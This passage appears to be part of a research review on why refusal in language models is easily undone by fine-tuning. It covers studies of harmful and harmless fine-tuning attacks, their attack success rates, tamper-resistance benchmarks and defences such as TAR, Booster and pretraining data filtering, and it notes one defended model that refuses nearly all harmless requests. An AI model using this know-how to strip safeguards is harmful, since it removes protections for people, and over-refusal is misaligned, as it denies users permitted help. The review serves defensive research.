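Refusal may be easy to undo partly because safety training changes the model so little. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on artificial languages in which some combinations of task and text counted as unsafe, and repeated parts of the analysis on Llama models. They found that safety training slightly changed the MLP weights. The change affected unsafe inputs much more than safe ones, and its output pointed mostly in directions that the original weights did not use.

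They then scaled this change up and down:

weights(α) = weights before safety training + α × change made by safety training

As α rose from 0 to 1, the model's behaviour changed mainly on unsafe inputs. Raising α above 1 made one of the weaker safety methods more robust. Lowering α to 0 removes the safety training, so there is always a path back to the unsafe model that barely affects ordinary use. Jain and colleagues did not test whether later fine-tuning follows that path. Their focus on MLP layers fits the finding that a chat model stays nearly as safe when its attention weights are replaced with the base model's.

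Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *No Two Devils Alike*, studied how fine-tuning breaks refusal in Llama-2-7B-chat. They divided refusal into three stages: recognising harm, starting the reply with a refusal, and completing the refusal. They compared two fine-tuned versions of the model, one trained on ten harmful requests with answers and the other on ten examples that gave the model a new identity. Both scored about 4.5 out of 5 for harmfulness, up from about 1 before fine-tuning.

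The internal damage differed between the two fine-tuned versions. In the original model and the version with a new identity, a simple classifier could detect harmful requests from about layer 14 onwards. In the version trained on harmful answers, the classifier still worked in the middle layers but became much less accurate after layer 19. In both fine-tuned versions, the largest change to the opening word came from the last MLP layer, which mainly raised the scores of words that begin a compliant answer.

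Redundancy would therefore protect refusal from both kinds of training only if it existed at every stage, not just in recognising harm. Leong and colleagues tested only one model, but classifiers in layers 14 to 16 stayed accurate after both kinds of training, which suggests a way to monitor a fine-tuned model.

Harmless training data can produce a similar failure. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 ordinary instructions, and its attack success rate rose from 6% to 75%. Training first on 10,000 extra safety examples reduced the final rate only to 60%. The fine-tuning on ordinary instructions also caused general damage, lowering the original model's MMLU accuracy from 69% to 55%. With LoRA, a gentler method that trains a small addition to the weights, 100 examples left the original model's attack success rate at 2%. Using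 5,000 examples raised it to 45%. MMLU accuracy was still 65%, so refusal can break without much general damage.

To see where refusal failed, Guo and colleagues applied the model's output step to the residual stream after each layer and calculated a margin:

margin = highest score of any refusal word − highest score of any compliance word

After the harmless fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and further. The refusal signal remained, but the compliance signal outweighed it, as in the third row of the made-up model's table.

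Guo and colleagues also copied internal states from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the final layer's state at the position of the first reply token restored 97% of the original margin. This result was almost guaranteed, because the model calculates its next-token scores from that state. Copying states from earlier layers restored less, which is more informative because it suggests that the fine-tuned model's later layers turned an intact signal into an answer.

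They attribute this fragility to sharpness, which measures how strongly the probability of a refusal responds to small changes in the weights. After fine-tuning, sharpness rose 11-fold in part of the last MLP layer, compared with 1.2-fold for a science quiz. But the increase may partly result from the failure, because sharpness depends on the gradient of the log-probability of refusing, which is small when the model is almost certain to refuse. For a single token with probability p, the gradient with respect to its logit is 1 − p, or 0.01 at p = 0.99 and 0.7 at p = 0.3. This wouldn't explain why the increase was concentrated in the last layers, so the location of the increase is better evidence for their explanation than its size.

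Refusal was also easy to restore. Ten safety examples reduced the attack success rate to zero after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Scores on three question-answering benchmarks mostly held up during the recovery, but these benchmarks don't test whether the model had started to refuse harmless requests.

Starting the reply with "I'm sorry" helped as well, reducing the rate from 60% to 2% in the model with the most extra safety training and from 86% to 35% in another. Refusal prefixes helped less in Leong and colleagues' models, where even supplying the first 50 tokens of a refusal cut unsafe replies only by about half. Training on harmful answers or a new identity may do deeper damage than training on ordinary instructions, though the two studies also used different models.

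### Frozen layers and changing heads

In one experiment, freezing early layers during fine-tuning helped preserve refusal, which would be surprising if refusal fails in late layers. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reports that 99.8% of attacks on Llama-2-7B-chat succeeded after fine-tuning on ten identity-changing examples. Freezing the bottom three layers reduced this to 79.6%, and freezing the bottom six reduced it to 1.2%.

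The difference between direct and total effects may resolve the conflict. Leong and colleagues measured which layers directly raised the scores of compliant words. A late layer can start raising these scores because its own weights have changed or because an early layer's output has changed. Freezing the early layers would prevent only the second. The result also comes from just ten examples, the only number at which freezing weights clearly helped in Wei and colleagues' experiment.

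*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) lists several other methods that freeze safety-critical parameters, and says they preserve basic safety effectively but limit how well a model can adapt to new tasks. Freezing more parameters protects more of the model's behaviour because training can change fewer of them.

There is less evidence about individual heads. *Surgery* (2026) scores each one using attention sinks, the tokens (usually the first) that receive attention a head doesn't need elsewhere. As the share of harmful training examples rose, more heads had positive scores. Disabling those heads after fine-tuning made the model less harmful, while disabling heads with negative scores made it more harmful. Harmful fine-tuning seems to involve a growing number of heads rather than damage a fixed few. No one seems to have frozen only the known safety heads and measured how long refusal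 lasts during fine-tuning, but Wei and colleagues' results suggest that it wouldn't last long.

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* reports that fine-tuning GPT-2 small on corrupted data impaired certain heads in the Mary-and-John circuit, which is unrelated to safety. The model relearned the task when trained on correct data. The circuit's backup heads did not prevent the damage, although the corrupted data taught the model wrong answers directly. We can't tell whether the backups slowed the damage without comparing the circuit to one that lacks them.

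### How much training defences withstand

A model trained to survive ablation can still fail under fine-tuning. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct whose training had simulated the removal of its refusal direction. They tampered with each model in nine ways, eight of them forms of fine-tuning, and searched over training settings for each. They scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complied, and excluded results where tampering lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by more than 10%. Under the most effective attack, every model scored above 0.74.

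TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training so the model learns to resist them, was the most durable defence in that comparison. It lowered the worst score by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. But before any tampering, its MMLU-Pro accuracy was 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

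Some defences did better against weaker fine-tuning, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. Hossain and colleagues tuned the settings of a defence called Booster, which then reduced Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. A variant of TAR reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 0.39 to 0.22. Against full-strength fine-tuning, neither defence brought the score of any of the three tested models below 0.82.

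Size did not help either. Llama-3-70B-Instruct has five times as many attention heads as the 8-billion-parameter version, but it scored 0.93 after harmful fine-tuning, compared with 0.83 for the smaller model. The number of heads is a poor measure of redundancy in refusal, and the larger model may have scored higher because it gives more convincing answers. Still, any redundancy that came with its size evidently wasn't enough to protect its safety against fine-tuning.

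Developers of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while independent testers have found that the best resist several hundred, according to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues. Qi and colleagues had warned in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that developers' own tests can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are. *Fool's Gold* (2026) concludes that testers need to design new attacks for each defended model.

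A model's behaviour before fine-tuning does not show how durable its safety will be. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), models with three different defences all refused every harmful request at first. After fine-tuning on data that included harmful examples, one still refused 50% of them and another only 20%. But the second model's replies scored as safer on a content filter, so the ranking depends on whether one counts refusals or judges the text.

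### Refusing to answer and not knowing the answer

A model that refuses a request still has the knowledge to answer it. Fine-tuning only has to change whether the model uses that knowledge, which may explain why so little training is enough. Guo and colleagues' 100 harmless examples amounted to about 25 training steps.

Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data. Their 6.9-billion-parameter models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on such text, more than ten times what existing defences added after pretraining could withstand. To undo the filtering, an attacker has to teach the model the missing material, not just make it willing to share what it knows.

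The step counts aren't directly comparable, because one study measured answers to harmful requests and the other measured knowledge of a subject. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt. Developers also have to choose which topics to filter before pretraining, and filtering suits specialised knowledge better than abilities with many legitimate uses, such as writing persuasively. Hossain and colleagues tested only defences based on refusal, so their negative results don't apply to filtering.

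Filtering dangerous material out of the training data doesn't depend on redundancy, because if the model can't produce a dangerous answer, it doesn't matter how many heads could refuse the request.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have measured how redundant a model's refusal is and then tested how much fine-tuning it survives. *HARC* (2026) comes closest, and reports fine-tuning several defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B on harmful examples. The HARC defence, which changes a small part of the model's internal space, failed after about 160 examples, roughly the same as ordinary safety training. Circuit breakers, which redirect the whole residual stream at two layers when the model processes harmful content, failed after about 400. The paper concludes that defences which change more of the stream are harder to undo.

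That would support a link between spread and durability, but the defences differ in many other ways, and changing more of the stream doesn't necessarily create backups. The model trained with a third defence, RepBend, seemed to resist fine-tuning, but it refused nearly all harmless requests in the over-refusal test, so its apparent durability means little.

In a better test, researchers would train several copies of one model on the same refusals, varying only how redundant refusal becomes. They could do this with existing methods, such as switching off random heads during training (Huang and colleagues), removing refusal directions (Coalson and Hong) or varying the opening words of refusals (Labunets). They would first check that the copies refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and perform general tasks about equally well. They would then measure redundancy by removing heads and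 directions until refusal fails, searching again for the most important ones after each removal.

Next, researchers would fine-tune every copy in the same way, with harmless data in one set of runs and harmful data in another, and record how many steps it takes for refusals to fall by half. They would need to repeat the runs with several random seeds and training settings, since a defence can look durable under one setting and fail under another.

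The copies would also need to start with equally strong refusal signals, because a stronger signal could last longer whether or not it has backups. In the made-up model, two heads that each add 1.5 and ten heads that each add 0.3 both add up to 3.0. If fine-tuning weakens all heads at the same rate, both versions stop refusing once they have lost just over two-thirds of the signal, and the extra heads make no difference. If it damages only a few heads at random, the ten-head version should usually last longer. The experiment would show which case is closer to what fine-tuning does.
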